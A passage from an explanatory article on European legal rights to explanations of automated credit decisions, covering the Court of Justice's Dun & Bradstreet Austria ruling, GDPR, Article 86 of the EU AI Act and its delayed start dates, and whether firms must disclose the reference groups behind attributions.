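US lenders at least have two named reference groups to follow. European law gives people broader rights to an explanation but does not specify a reference.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerns a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. A court-appointed expert in Austria said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

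The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Austrian court could find it enough for the company to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

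The judgment doesn't mention attributions or reference groups. Its wording covers how a company used someone's data to reach a result, and the reference is usually part of the explanation, not of the score. A company could therefore argue that it need not disclose the reference. An applicant could reply that "your income lowered your score" is not intelligible unless the company says whose income it was compared with. The Court has not decided this point.

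The Court's suggestion doesn't avoid selective reporting either. An account of which changes would have reversed the decision is a counterfactual explanation, the type Hinns and colleagues studied. A company could truthfully tell a woman that a higher income would have reversed the decision and leave out that being a man would have reversed it too.

The judgment is more helpful on secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access just because a trade secret is involved. Reference rows are other people's data, so if a dispute depended on them, an authority or court could examine them without making them public and recalculate the attributions with other reference data.

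Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III that have legal or similarly significant effects which the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Cobalt, Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment. Unlike the GDPR rule at issue in the Austrian case, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

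The start date is uncertain. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as its general date of application. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the high-risk systems in Annex III. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general date still stands and only the dates for individual obligations and certain kinds of system have changed. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Article 86.

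On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and most rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that the right begins then too.

Article 86 does not mention a reference or baseline either. "Main elements of the decision" could cover the features that mattered most, but which features those are depends on the reference used. The duty also falls on the organization that uses the system, not the one that developed it. A bank that buys its scores and explanations from another company may not know which reference group that company used, and would have to ask before telling the applicant.
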